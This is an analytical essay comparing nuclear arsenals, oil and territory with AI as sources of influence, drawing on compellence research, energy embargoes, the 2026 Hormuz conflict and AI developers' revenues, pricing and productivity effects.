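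A forecast of a company's influence can be checked if it names a specific decision, but nobody can check a forecast that a company will be very influential because it will have the best model. For example, a forecaster could predict that a particular health ministry will move its patient records to the company's system within two years, with a probability of 40 percent if the company offers its best model and 10 percent if it does not. In Dahl's terms, the weight of the company's influence over that ministry on that one decision would be the difference, 0.3. The forecaster should also record beforehand how competent the company's sales staff are and whether the ministry is free to change supplier, so that if the ministry doesn't move its records, nobody can defend the forecast by deciding afterwards that the company didn't try hard enough.

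## What nuclear arsenals can and cannot compel

The seizure of the *Pueblo* led to one of many disputes in which a nuclear arsenal did not get its owner what it wanted. American nuclear weapons also did not help free the embassy staff whom Iran took hostage in 1979. Scholars have long accepted that nuclear weapons help deter attacks, but they disagree about whether they help win concessions. An arsenal is a useful benchmark for AI because it is very effective as a deterrent but of doubtful value for most other purposes.

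### Why a threat that deters may not compel

Deterrence means using threats to prevent an action, such as an invasion. Compellence, a term from the American strategist Thomas Schelling, means using threats to force an action, such as the return of a province.

The case for nuclear compellence is that a nuclear strike would do so much harm that even a small risk of one should be enough to make a government concede. Suppose a government values a disputed province at 10 and the harm from a nuclear strike at 10,000. It should give up the province if it thinks the chance of a strike is greater than 1 in 1,000.

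Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, argued that nuclear weapons are unusually poor tools for compelling other states, and gave fuller reasons in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book. Nuclear weapons are bad for seizing things. An army can occupy a city or rescue hostages, but a bomb would destroy the city and kill the hostages. Carrying out the threat would also do the attacker great harm, since it could expect sanctions, isolation and new alliances against it.

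Whether a state would accept those consequences depends on what is at stake. A state facing conquest might, so its threat to retaliate is believable. A nuclear threat to gain a province is less believable, because the state making it would survive a refusal. When Britain told Argentina to leave the Falkland Islands in 1982, Argentina could refuse without much fear of a nuclear attack, because losing the islands did not threaten Britain's survival.

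Schelling suggested getting round this problem with a threat that leaves something to chance. A leader who puts nuclear bombers on alert does not have to promise a deliberate attack. The alert itself makes an accident or a loss of control more likely, and the other side may give way to end the danger. But both sides share the danger, and leaders dislike giving up control. Sechser and Fuhrmann find serious nuclear risk-taking in only two crises among the failed threats they list.

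Moral objections also make nuclear threats less believable. The Economist's *Russia’s invasion of Ukraine has eroded the nuclear taboo* describes a 1999 paper in which the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued that deterrence alone could not explain why nobody had used nuclear weapons since 1945, and that leaders had also come to see their use as wrong in itself. The public may hold this norm less firmly. According to *Nuclear taboo*, an article on Kris Yotam's wiki, surveys in several countries found that most people would endorse a nuclear strike if it were the most effective option, though fewer did when it would kill many civilians.

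### Counting threats and counting crises

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested their argument on 210 compellent threats that states issued between 1918 and 2001. In each one, a state demanded a change and threatened force if the target refused. Some threats came from more than one state, so there are 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of these pairs. A threat counted as successful only if the target voluntarily met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

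Challengers with nuclear weapons succeeded 20 percent of the time, and challengers without them 32 percent. When only the challenger had nuclear weapons, the success rate was 16 percent, compared with 33 percent in all other cases.

After adjusting for conventional strength, the stakes and other factors, Sechser and Fuhrmann estimated the chance of success at 29 percent for a nuclear challenger and 41 percent for a non-nuclear one. The difference was not statistically significant, so it does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The result also held when they counted partial compliance, or compliance after limited fighting, as success. With only 49 cases, a small nuclear advantage could go unnoticed, but a large one would be hard to miss unless nuclear states were also making harder demands.

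Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Winning with the Bomb*, reached a more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons. They used the International Crisis Behavior data set, a standard list of crises, for 1945 to 2000. States with nuclear weapons were more likely to prevail over states without them, and these crises were shorter than those in which neither side had any. The advantage shrank or disappeared when both sides had nuclear weapons.

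In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) looked only at crises between nuclear powers, which he treated as contests in risk-taking. The side with the larger arsenal can do more damage than it would suffer, and can therefore run greater risks. In a later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, he found that the state with the larger arsenal was more than ten times as likely as its opponent to achieve its basic goals.

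That estimate is uncertain because it comes from 52 pairs of opponents in only 20 crises, so several observations often describe the same event. Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reanalysed the data in *Survivability not Superiority* and found that an arsenal's ability to survive an attack seemed to matter more than its size. They warned against strong conclusions in either direction, because the sample is small and the results change with the statistical model. If survivability does matter more than size, AI that helped an enemy find missile submarines could weaken an arsenal even if the number of warheads stayed the same.

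Few cases in any of these studies involved a nuclear threat. *Compelling with the Bomb* (Downes and Glaser, 2024) counted those in which a state demanded change and explicitly or implicitly threatened to use nuclear weapons.

| Study | Cases involving nuclear-armed states | Share with a nuclear compellent threat |
|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | About 50 compellent threats | 12 percent |
| Beardsley and Asal | 79 pairs in 36 crises | 6 percent |
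| Kroenig | 52 pairs in 20 crises | 17 percent |

These studies therefore mostly measure whether owning nuclear weapons helps a state in its disputes. That is a fair test of the claim that an arsenal influences every negotiation its owner enters, but it shows little about what happens when a leader threatens to use the weapons.

### Why the answers differ

Researchers disagree partly because they define winning differently. In 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Many studies record this as a victory for a nuclear power, but Sechser and Fuhrmann record a failed threat, because Iraq ignored the ultimatum and the allies had to fight. They are right to do so in a study of compellence, because a compellent threat is meant to get its result without a war.

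They also object that about 85 percent of the observations in the crisis data contain no coercive threat. For example, the data set lists the 1964 rescue of hostages in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow. Kroenig defended the data on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, saying they were well tested and widely accepted. That is true, but it does not answer the objection about the Congo.

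The 1969 border crisis between China and the Soviet Union shows how much can depend on how researchers code a single case. After Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol in March, Moscow wanted Beijing to resume border talks. In June, Soviet bombers practised attacks on mock-ups of Chinese nuclear sites, but China still refused. In August, Soviet diplomats began asking other governments how they would react to an attack on those sites, and the CIA director leaked the news. Chinese leaders ordered people and factories out of the big cities, and in October they agreed to talks without conditions.

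The data in *Standoffs* list the Soviet threat against China as a failure because the two sides had fought. Sechser and Fuhrmann concede elsewhere in the book that the threat apparently worked, but call the success feeble because China then gave up nothing in the talks. Downes and Glaser count it as a success because the Soviets had demanded only that China negotiate. This coding follows Dahl's definition more closely, though the Soviets gained little.

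Recoding can also remove successes. Sechser and Fuhrmann count ten successful threats by nuclear states, including two that the Soviet Union made in 1956, telling Britain and France to leave the Suez Canal. Downes and Glaser think that both countries very probably withdrew for other reasons.

Downes and Glaser find only ten nuclear compellent threats since 1945, three of which succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 and the second Soviet threat to China. Even the Japanese case is uncertain, because the Soviet Union invaded Manchuria three days after the bombing of Hiroshima. Ten cases are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were a random sample, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7 and 65 percent.

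A harder problem is that governments choose which disputes to enter and what to demand. A post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which a strong state demands 90 percent of what is in dispute and a weak state demands 30 percent. If each gets its way half the time, their success rates are identical, but the strong state gains 45 percent on average and the weak one 15 percent.

Nuclear states do not seem to have picked the more serious disputes. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that only 51 percent of these states' demands concerned territory or leadership, compared with 72 percent for other states. The check is rough, because a demand for territory could mean a village or half a country. Beardsley, in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, added that states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. Ambitious states and states with dangerous neighbours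 are more likely to build them, and their disputes may be unusual as a result.

Downes and Glaser think this choice also explains why the size of an arsenal predicts so little. A government that knows its opponent has nuclear weapons can back down early. If it stays in the dispute, it probably cares a great deal about the outcome, which then depends on what each side learns about the other's determination. The nuclear balance should have more effect when the threat is a surprise, as it was for Japan, whose leaders did not know that the bomb existed. Their argument, which they later published as *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, fits the cases well, but it is based on only ten threats.

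Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, which helps explain why estimates of an arsenal's average effect change with the choice of cases. The evidence is good enough to reject the idea that an arsenal gives its owner a large advantage in every dispute, but it can't rule out that a nuclear threat sometimes works, especially when the state making it has a great deal to lose.

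### What an arsenal can provide

An arsenal does seem to protect its owner. In *Nuclear weapons as shields* (2009), Beardsley and Asal found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violent aggression during crises, although nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred. Because opponents hesitate to strike back hard, the owner may be able to use its conventional forces more freely. This resembles the spillover Art described, but within military affairs.

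Russia's war in Ukraine is the most important recent example. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* describes Russia as trying both to coerce Ukraine and to deter the West. Ukraine did not surrender in that period, and Western governments sent it weapons but not combat troops. Early in the war, Tannenwald thought the threats were more about keeping NATO out than about using nuclear weapons.

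This looks like another case in which deterrence worked and compellence failed, but it is hard to know how much the threats achieved. Western leaders had other reasons to avoid a war with Russia, including the number of their soldiers its conventional forces could have killed. Some commentators think that the West believed a bluff and gave Ukraine too little help, while others worry that more help could have led to nuclear war. Choosing between these views requires an estimate of what the West would have sent without Russia's threats.

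Observers also disagree about how the war has affected the nuclear taboo. The Economist's article argued that the war had eroded it, whereas World Politics Review's *The War in Ukraine May Actually Be Strengthening the Nuclear Taboo* suggested the opposite.

Nuclear weapons can also give a state influence over its allies. Downes and Glaser discuss a theory that merely acquiring them brings concessions, and point out that three of its four supporting cases involve allies. They also describe how Israel in 1973 and Pakistan in 1990 sent nuclear signals to try to draw the United States into a crisis. Such a signal can work only on a government that cares how the crisis turns out.

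An arsenal also brings status, although using it could damage that status. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia only intimidates with nuclear weapons* argues that nuclear weapons are central to Russia's reputation as a great power, and that using them against Ukraine would almost certainly fail and would damage that reputation. Estonia borders Russia and has an interest in persuading others not to be intimidated, but its argument that nuclear weapons have limited battlefield value is consistent with Sechser and Fuhrmann's.

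### Which of these limits apply to AI

Nuclear weapons are hard to use on a limited scale. A government can vary its signals, from a speech to an alert or a test explosion, but even the smallest nuclear attack would cross a line that nobody has crossed since 1945. Smaller weapons do not remove that line, although the Union of Concerned Scientists warns in *What Is the Nuclear Taboo and Is Putin About to Break It?* that leaders may see them as more usable. Using an AI model involves no such threshold. The same model can draft one letter for a clerk or answer questions from millions of customers, and its owner can stop at any point.

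There is also no legal market in nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear members to transfer them to anyone, so they can offer allies protection but can't legally sell warheads. AI developers, by contrast, sell access to their models. There is also no general taboo against using AI, though people may object strongly to particular uses, such as letting a machine decide whom to kill.

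AI therefore lacks the main properties that limit a nuclear arsenal to so few uses, but a company that tries to coerce others with AI can still find, as nuclear states do, that its threats are not believed. Suppose a developer threatens to switch off a health ministry's systems unless the government drops a new tax. Switching them off would endanger patients, frighten other customers and invite the government to take control of the company. The government may reasonably conclude that the developer would rather pay the tax than carry out the threat.

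Unlike a nuclear state, the developer can make a smaller threat, such as raising its prices or delaying an upgrade. The ministry is more likely to believe this threat because carrying it out would harm the developer less. But it would also harm the ministry less, so the government may accept the harm and keep the tax.

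## What oil wealth and territory can be turned into

Oil and gas, unlike warheads, have a legal market, so their owner can turn them into money within weeks. Turning them into influence takes longer and often fails. An exporter can spend its income on weapons, aid, investments and political support at home, or it can withhold supplies until its customers change their policies. A ministry that depends on a single AI developer is in much the same position as a country that depends on a single gas supplier.

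### What oil money buys

Oil income seems to be most useful for staying in power. Using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, the political scientist Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that states more reliant on oil exports were more authoritarian. He suggested that governments with oil income can pay for large security forces, and can tax lightly and spend generously, which weakens demand for a say in government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after finding no such effect when they followed individual countries over a much longer period. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied that the effect appeared only after governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies in the 1970s.

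According to the Wilson Center's *Petro-Aggression*, an article on the work of the political scientist Jeff Colgan, oil revenue gave Libya's Muammar Qaddafi unusual freedom from domestic pressure, and military spending reached 25 percent of revenue in some years. Qaddafi stayed in power for more than 40 years. But that spending did not win his war in Chad, where much poorer forces in pickup trucks routed the Libyan army in 1987.

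Colgan's *Petro-Aggression* (2013) defines a petrostate as a state whose net oil exports make up at least 10 percent of its GDP. Petrostates get into militarised disputes (threats and shows of force as well as fighting) at a rate more than 50 percent higher than other states, a gap that opened only around 1970. The book reports that petrostates with revolutionary governments were about 250 percent more likely to start disputes than other petrostates. Colgan's explanation is that revolutions bring risk-takers to power, and oil money then frees them from people at home who might restrain them.

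Researchers disagree about how solid this pattern is. Hye Ryeon Jang and Benjamin Smith argue that a single conflict, the Iran–Iraq War, produces the result, but Colgan (2021) disputes this in *Oil and War*. De Soysa, Gartzke and Lie (2011) found that oil exporters fight fewer wars but start more low-level disputes, and suggested that they take risks because powerful importers protect them. If money for weapons were the main cause, high oil prices should bring more disputes. Hendrix (2017) found that they do in *Oil prices and interstate conflict*, but Blankenship, Hasan and colleagues (2024) found that the expected number of disputes a petrostate starts each year falls from 0.025 to 0.012 as prices rise from low to high. These studies measure how often petrostates fight, not whether they win.

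The Gulf monarchies have mostly used their money in other ways. Hagerdal (2021) describes Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) as states with limited military capabilities that start few disputes and stay close to the United States. Their results have been mixed:

- **Aid to Egypt.** These three states promised Egypt $12 billion after its army took power in 2013. Egypt later handed two Red Sea islands to Saudi Arabia, but in 2016 it voted for a Russian resolution on Syria that the Saudis opposed.
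- **The war in Yemen.** Saudi Arabia had one of the world's largest military budgets when it intervened against the Houthi movement in 2015. The Houthis still held the capital when the two sides agreed a truce seven years later.
- **The boycott of Qatar.** In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Bahrain and Egypt cut ties with Qatar and issued 13 demands, including the closure of the broadcaster Al Jazeera. Qatar had gas money of its own with which to support its banks and find new suppliers, and the boycott ended in 2021 with Al Jazeera still on air.

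Money worked best where the other side was willing to sell. Gulf funds have found willing sellers in AI too, and are buying chips and stakes in developers.

### When withholding supply can work

To put serious pressure on customers by withholding oil or gas, an exporter must supply a large share of the market and be able to bear its own losses for long enough. Other producers must also lack the spare capacity to replace its supply, and customers must have no good substitutes.

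A simple calculation shows why market share matters so much. Suppose that losing 1 percent of world supply raises the oil price by 10 percent. A country with 10 percent of the market halves its exports, while a group with 40 percent cuts its exports by an eighth. Both remove 5 percent of world supply, so the price rises by half either way, but their incomes change very differently:

Country with 10 percent: 0.5 × 1.5 = 75 percent of its former income

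Group with 40 percent: 0.875 × 1.5 = 131 percent of its former income

The Arab producers met most of these conditions in October 1973, when they cut output and stopped selling to the United States because it supported Israel in that year's war. American oilfields no longer had the spare capacity that had softened an embargo in 1967. Prices rose so much that the exporters earned more even though they sold less oil.

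Even so, the embargo was small. Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), estimates that it removed about 4 percent of the output of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), for a few months at most. Oil companies sent Arab oil to other customers and non-Arab oil to the United States. Colgan blames price controls for the queues at American petrol stations. He attributes more of the price rise to a separate decision by OPEC governments than to the embargo. They raised the official price on which they taxed oil companies from $2.90 to $11.65 a barrel.

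The embargo ended after five months without the Israeli withdrawal that the Arab governments had demanded. It did affect Japan and the European Community, which were not its main target but depended more on Arab oil. Within weeks of its start, both issued statements closer to the Arab position. This fits the argument in *The Oil Weapon*, from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies, that oil cuts are hard to aim and so also hurt friendly countries. *The Oil Weapon* adds that frightened importers will pay heavily to reduce their dependence, which later costs the exporter income.

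Pipeline gas is easier than oil to use against a particular country, because a buyer that relies on a pipeline can't easily switch to another supplier. In 2021 Russia supplied about 45 percent of the European Union's gas imports. State-owned Gazprom cut off Poland and Bulgaria in April 2022 when they refused to pay in roubles, and by September it had stopped deliveries through Nord Stream, its main pipeline to Germany. The wholesale price in Europe passed €300 per megawatt-hour that August, more than ten times its usual level before 2021.

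Many European companies made a real but minor concession by accepting the new payment arrangements. Their governments kept their sanctions and went on arming Ukraine. Europe replaced much of the Russian gas with shipped liquefied gas, and consumption fell by about 13 percent in 2022, helped by a mild winter. Gazprom couldn't redirect the gas to China because no pipeline ran there from the fields that had supplied Europe. In 2023 it reported its first annual loss in more than twenty years. Russia's market share did not stop Europe from finding substitutes, and Russia permanently lost most of its sales to its best customer.

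### Whether OPEC restrains its members

Many people credit OPEC with the power to set the oil price by limiting production. Colgan tested this claim in four ways, mainly with data from 1982 to 2009. OPEC began giving its members quotas in 1982.

- **Joining.** Members' output grew at almost the same rate in the five years after they joined as in the five years before.
- **Cheating.** OPEC as a whole produced more than its quotas allowed in 96 percent of months, and its nine main members exceeded theirs by 10 percent on average.
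- **Changes in quotas.** These explained at most 1.8 percent of the monthly variation in the nine members' output.
- **Rate of extraction.** OPEC members extract a smaller share of their reserves each year than other producers. After Colgan adjusted for reserves per head, investment risk and other factors, the remaining difference was not statistically significant.

Colgan estimates that OPEC membership lowers extraction by about 0.7 percentage points a year, but the margin of error runs from a cut of 2.6 points to an increase of 1.2, so members could still be restraining output substantially. The findings that members cheat on their quotas and that quota changes make little difference to output are more convincing evidence against restraint. Colgan also finds weak evidence that Saudi Arabia restricts output on its own.

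OPEC's reputation may benefit its members more than its quotas do. Colgan found that membership is associated with diplomatic missions from about nine additional countries, roughly the same effect as having nuclear weapons. Ecuador gained missions from eleven countries around the time it joined in 1973. Its recent emergence as a significant oil exporter might explain some of these, but it gained eighteen more after rejoining in 2007. Roger Stern made a similar point about the embargo in *Implausible oil weapon constrains policy* (2006), arguing that belief in the oil weapon has power even though the weapon itself has none.

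### Who can stop the tankers

Hughes and Long, in *Is there an oil weapon?*, argue that the usual debate focuses on the wrong part of the industry. They treat extraction, transport and refining as separate markets and ask who could force a lasting reduction in physical supply at each stage. For transport by sea, they measure the concentration of naval power by squaring each navy's share of the total weight of ocean-going warships and adding the results. Four equal navies would score 4 × 0.25², or 0.25, while two navies with shares of 90 and 10 percent would score 0.82.

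Hughes and Long conclude that the United States and its allies have a near monopoly of power on the open ocean. In *Reconceptualizing the link between energy and security*, a summary of their article, they call the United States "the real monopolist in energy markets" and say that producers such as Saudi Arabia and Iran have relatively little leverage. Their best example of power at sea is the blockade of Japan in the Second World War, which left the Japanese armed forces almost without fuel. German submarines did great damage to Allied oil shipments in 1942, but only until the Allies learned to sink the submarines.

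The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has been a hard test of this argument. Iran produces only a small share of the world's oil, but its missiles, drones and mines can reach ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a fifth of the world's oil before the war. The oil that Iran kept off the market was therefore mostly its neighbours'. Its own exports at first rose to about 2.1 million barrels a day as its forces let tankers with Iranian oil through, according to Newsbeast's *Έτσι εκβιάζει η Τεχεράνη την παγκόσμια αγορά πετρελαίου*, a Greek report from March.

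An American blockade of Iranian ports then took away most of that advantage. In May, Semafor's *How to win an energy war* described a government without export revenue and an oil industry running out of storage. It also cited an analyst who thought Iran was close to a deal that would end the blockade and ease sanctions in return for almost no nuclear concessions. The two sides reached an agreement in June, but it broke down. By mid-August traffic was near a standstill again, as Saul, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*.

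Iran also benefited when its opponents lost other export routes. Saudi Arabia can pipe oil across the country to Yanbu, on the Red Sea, but The Jerusalem Post's *How the Iran war could affect oil prices, Gulf exports* reported in September that attacks had shut the pipeline and that loading at Yanbu had stopped. But the US military said in October that it had helped Gulf countries export 1.5 billion barrels through the strait since the summer. Over four months that would be about 12 million barrels a day, more than half the pre-war flow, though the figure comes from a party to the war.

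After nearly nine months, Iran had not obtained what it wanted. In November, The Times of Israel's *Hormuz tankers hit in apparent Iranian attacks as Qataris visit Tehran* still listed Iran's conditions as an end to the war on all fronts, the release of frozen assets and the lifting of oil sanctions and the blockade. Gulf News' *Study points to limits of Strait of Hormuz as central strategic lever* cites an Israeli research centre's view that closing the strait is self-defeating because nearly all of Iran's own oil passes through it. The centre is right that closure hurts Iran, but a government that fears for its survival may accept losses that would deter a government in a trade dispute.

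The war supports Hughes and Long's view of American sea power, since the US Navy could cut off most of Iran's exports. But they underestimated what a weak navy can do beside a narrow strait, where they expected geography to give only a temporary or modest advantage. Iran's military position let it disrupt a fifth of the world's oil and take part in the bargaining, but not dictate the terms.

### Whether conquest pays

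Iran could threaten the strait because it already held the coast. Taking another country's territory to gain resources costs much more, and scholars disagree about whether it is still worthwhile. In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman studied occupations of industrial societies, including Nazi rule in western Europe and Soviet control of eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless occupier can profit from them.

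He starts from the fact that industrial economies produce far more than their people need to survive, which leaves a large surplus to take. Occupiers can control the railways, power stations and government offices that everyone depends on. Most people keep working, because resisting alone is dangerous and achieves little. After the armistice of 1940, Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, far more than it cost.

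Even a ruthless occupier's profits may not last. The Soviet Union took machinery and goods from East Germany until 1953, but by the 1970s it was selling oil to its eastern European allies below the world price, partly to keep them stable.

Stephen Brooks replied in a 1999 article and in *Producing Security* (2005) that the most advanced economies had become harder to exploit. An occupier can easily check a steelworker's output but not whether an engineer is doing her best work, and engineers can often emigrate. Controls on travel and communication that suppress resistance also slow research. Companies now spread production over many countries, so an invader may capture a factory that makes one component and depends on foreign suppliers for the rest. An invader who seized Taiwan's chip factories, for example, would still need Dutch, Japanese and American equipment and people to service it.

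Brooks's argument is plausible but largely untested, because nobody has occupied a highly advanced economy since these changes. It also applies much less to mines and oilfields, which cannot be moved out of an occupier's reach. An army that seized an AI developer's data centre might get working chips and a copy of the model, but lose most of the staff who would have built the next model.

### Four resources compared

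The entries for AI in this table follow from how developers run and sell models, and are more tentative than the others.

| Resource | Gain per unit | Time needed | What is lost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arsenal | High for deterring attack, low for most demands | Years to build, minutes to threaten | Reputation and allies, if the owner attacks | Any target that doubts the threat |
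| Oil | Steady as income; withholding needs a large share of supply | Weeks for money, months or more for concessions | Sales and future customers | Rival producers, navies, buyers with substitutes |
| Territory | High for mines and older industry, lower for research | Months or years | War damage, garrison costs, skilled people | Defending armies, residents, foreign suppliers |
| AI | Useful for many tasks, but influence requires people to act on the output | Minutes for output, much longer for changes in organisations | Computing, electricity, staff costs, goodwill | Chip and power suppliers, customers, courts, governments |

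## From AI capability to money

The money an AI model makes or saves can go to the company that owns the model, to the people who use it or, through taxes, to a state. Suppose a model lets an accountancy firm prepare tax returns in half the time. If no other model can do this, the developer can charge the firm almost as much as it saves. If several can, the price falls and the firm keeps most of the saving, at least until other accountants use AI too and it has to lower its fees. The state gains only if somebody's taxable income or spending rises. A developer's revenue can therefore grow quickly while the economy hardly changes, or stay low while the economy benefits greatly.

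### What the owners earn

AI companies usually describe their growth by a run rate, which is current revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a run rate of about $81 billion at the end of October 2026, up from about $71 billion a month earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Anthropic reported the figure to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public in November. No regulator has verified it, as Anthropic had to state on the cover of *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But investors can sue a company over false statements in such a filing, so the figure is better evidence than a leaked one.

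The latest revenue figure for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a leak from unnamed people cited in *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. They put the company's run rate at about $50 billion at the end of November, and said that it had not grown for two months and was nearly 20 percent below the company's own forecast. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, has said publicly that the run rate was close to $50 billion at the end of September, but the claim that it has since stopped growing rests only on the unnamed sources.

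Run rates are also easy to inflate. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that a company can calculate one from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its run rate. Booked revenue is a firmer measure. Anthropic booked $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI booked about $10 billion in that quarter, according to an anonymous source cited in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

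The gap between the companies is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Both sell some of their services through cloud companies, which rent out computing over the internet. According to a Russian article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), Anthropic includes those sales in its revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them.

Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter came to $17.5 billion, which left an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Computing and infrastructure accounted for $9.9 billion of the expenses (The Tribune 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*). Anthropic also reports an adjusted profit of 15 percent of revenue, which excludes shares paid to staff and charges for matching employees' donations. Paying staff in shares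 is a real cost to the other shareholders, so the adjusted figure is generous. Still, the business brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent on operations in the first half of the year (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its net loss of $80.7 billion for those six months was mostly an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue. The Financial Times put the loss at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). The company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, roughly 80 percent more than it had projected, as The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion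 This Year* (2026) first reported. It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027, even with revenue tripling to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). The $130 billion that OpenAI says it holds would last about three years at that rate.

Investors therefore provide much of the money that developers spend. Anthropic's share sale in November raised $81.3 billion, nearly five times what its customers had paid it in the previous quarter. Its founders kept 50.1 percent of the votes on most shareholder matters, and an independent trust elects most of the board, so the buyers got a claim on future profits but little command of the AI. Selling shares raises money faster than selling access to AI does, but only while investors expect large profits. OpenAI has already had to reduce the size of its latest funding round and the valuation it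 asked for.

### How competition wears down the rent

Economists use "rent" for income beyond what a supplier needs to stay in business. A developer earns rent from a model while customers can't get equally good results elsewhere, and recent events at OpenAI suggest that this period can be short. OpenAI's sales rose sharply after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, then stalled. The Journal's sources blame the stall largely on the poor reception of OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2. Meanwhile, Google's new Neon model was gaining market share, according to data Forlini cites from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models.

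Developers also compete on price. In October OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine office work, at half the price of two other models in its range. Anthropic estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by more than $5 billion, because customers used its models much more.

These figures greatly understate how fast the price of any fixed level of ability has fallen, because customers keep moving to newer and more expensive models. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Tokens are the short pieces of text that models process. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across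 tasks*, by the research organisation Epoch AI (2025), found that prices for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. A developer that stopped improving its model would soon have little to sell, unlike an oil producer, which can sell the same grade of crude for decades.

Models with published weights push prices down further, because many companies can offer the same model and compete mainly on computing costs. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best of these models trailed the frontier by about three months on average. Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in December 2026.

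A simple example shows how much the length of the lead matters. Suppose a new model cost $5 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month above its running costs until a free equivalent appears:

Lead of 3 months: 3 × $1 billion − $5 billion = −$2 billion

Lead of 12 months: 12 × $1 billion − $5 billion = $7 billion

In practice, a developer loses customers more slowly than its lead in test scores shrinks, because the scores don't measure reliability, security or the trouble of switching. A bank that has built its procedures around one model may keep paying for it after a cheaper one catches up. Demand has also exceeded Anthropic's available computing power, which gives the company less reason to cut prices.

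But a shortage of computing also raises the developer's costs. Anthropic bought $5 billion of computing capacity on expensive short-term contracts in the third quarter. Its revenue for each dollar spent on computing fell from $2.08 to $1.72 in three months, according to a brokerage report cited in Business Today's *Anthropic's $1.4 trillion IPO faces a $901 billion question* (2026). Nearly half of its revenue passes through online marketplaces owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing models. Part of the rent from a good model therefore goes to the chips' owners, and the cloud companies are well placed to take more of it.

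### Productivity and the work AI does not speed up

A user's gain depends on the whole job, including the parts that AI does not speed up. If s is the share of the working time that AI accelerates and k is how many times faster that part becomes, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the time the job now takes as a share of the old time. Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours of a 40-hour project writing code and 20 hours meeting customers, testing and waiting for approval, so s is 0.5. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, k is 10, the coding takes 2 hours and the project takes 22, which is a speed-up of 40/22, or about 1.82. Even if the coding took no time, the other 20 hours would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed 2.

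The formula also shows that using AI for more of the work can help more than speeding up the coding further. Making the coding a hundred times faster instead of ten raises the overall speed-up only from 1.82 to 1.98. Keeping the tenfold speed-up but extending it to 4 hours of the other work, so that s is 0.6, raises it to 2.17. Computer scientists call the formula Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning in 1967 to show the limits of running a program on many processors.

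Software development shows this pattern. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If coding became 2.8 times faster and releases rose by a factor of 1.3, the formula gives s as about 0.36, as if coding were a little over a third of the work of producing a release. This figure is rough, because 180 percent is the highest estimate and more activity is not the same as more speed. The downloads suggest a further bottleneck outside the developers' control, since people have limited time and interest for new software.

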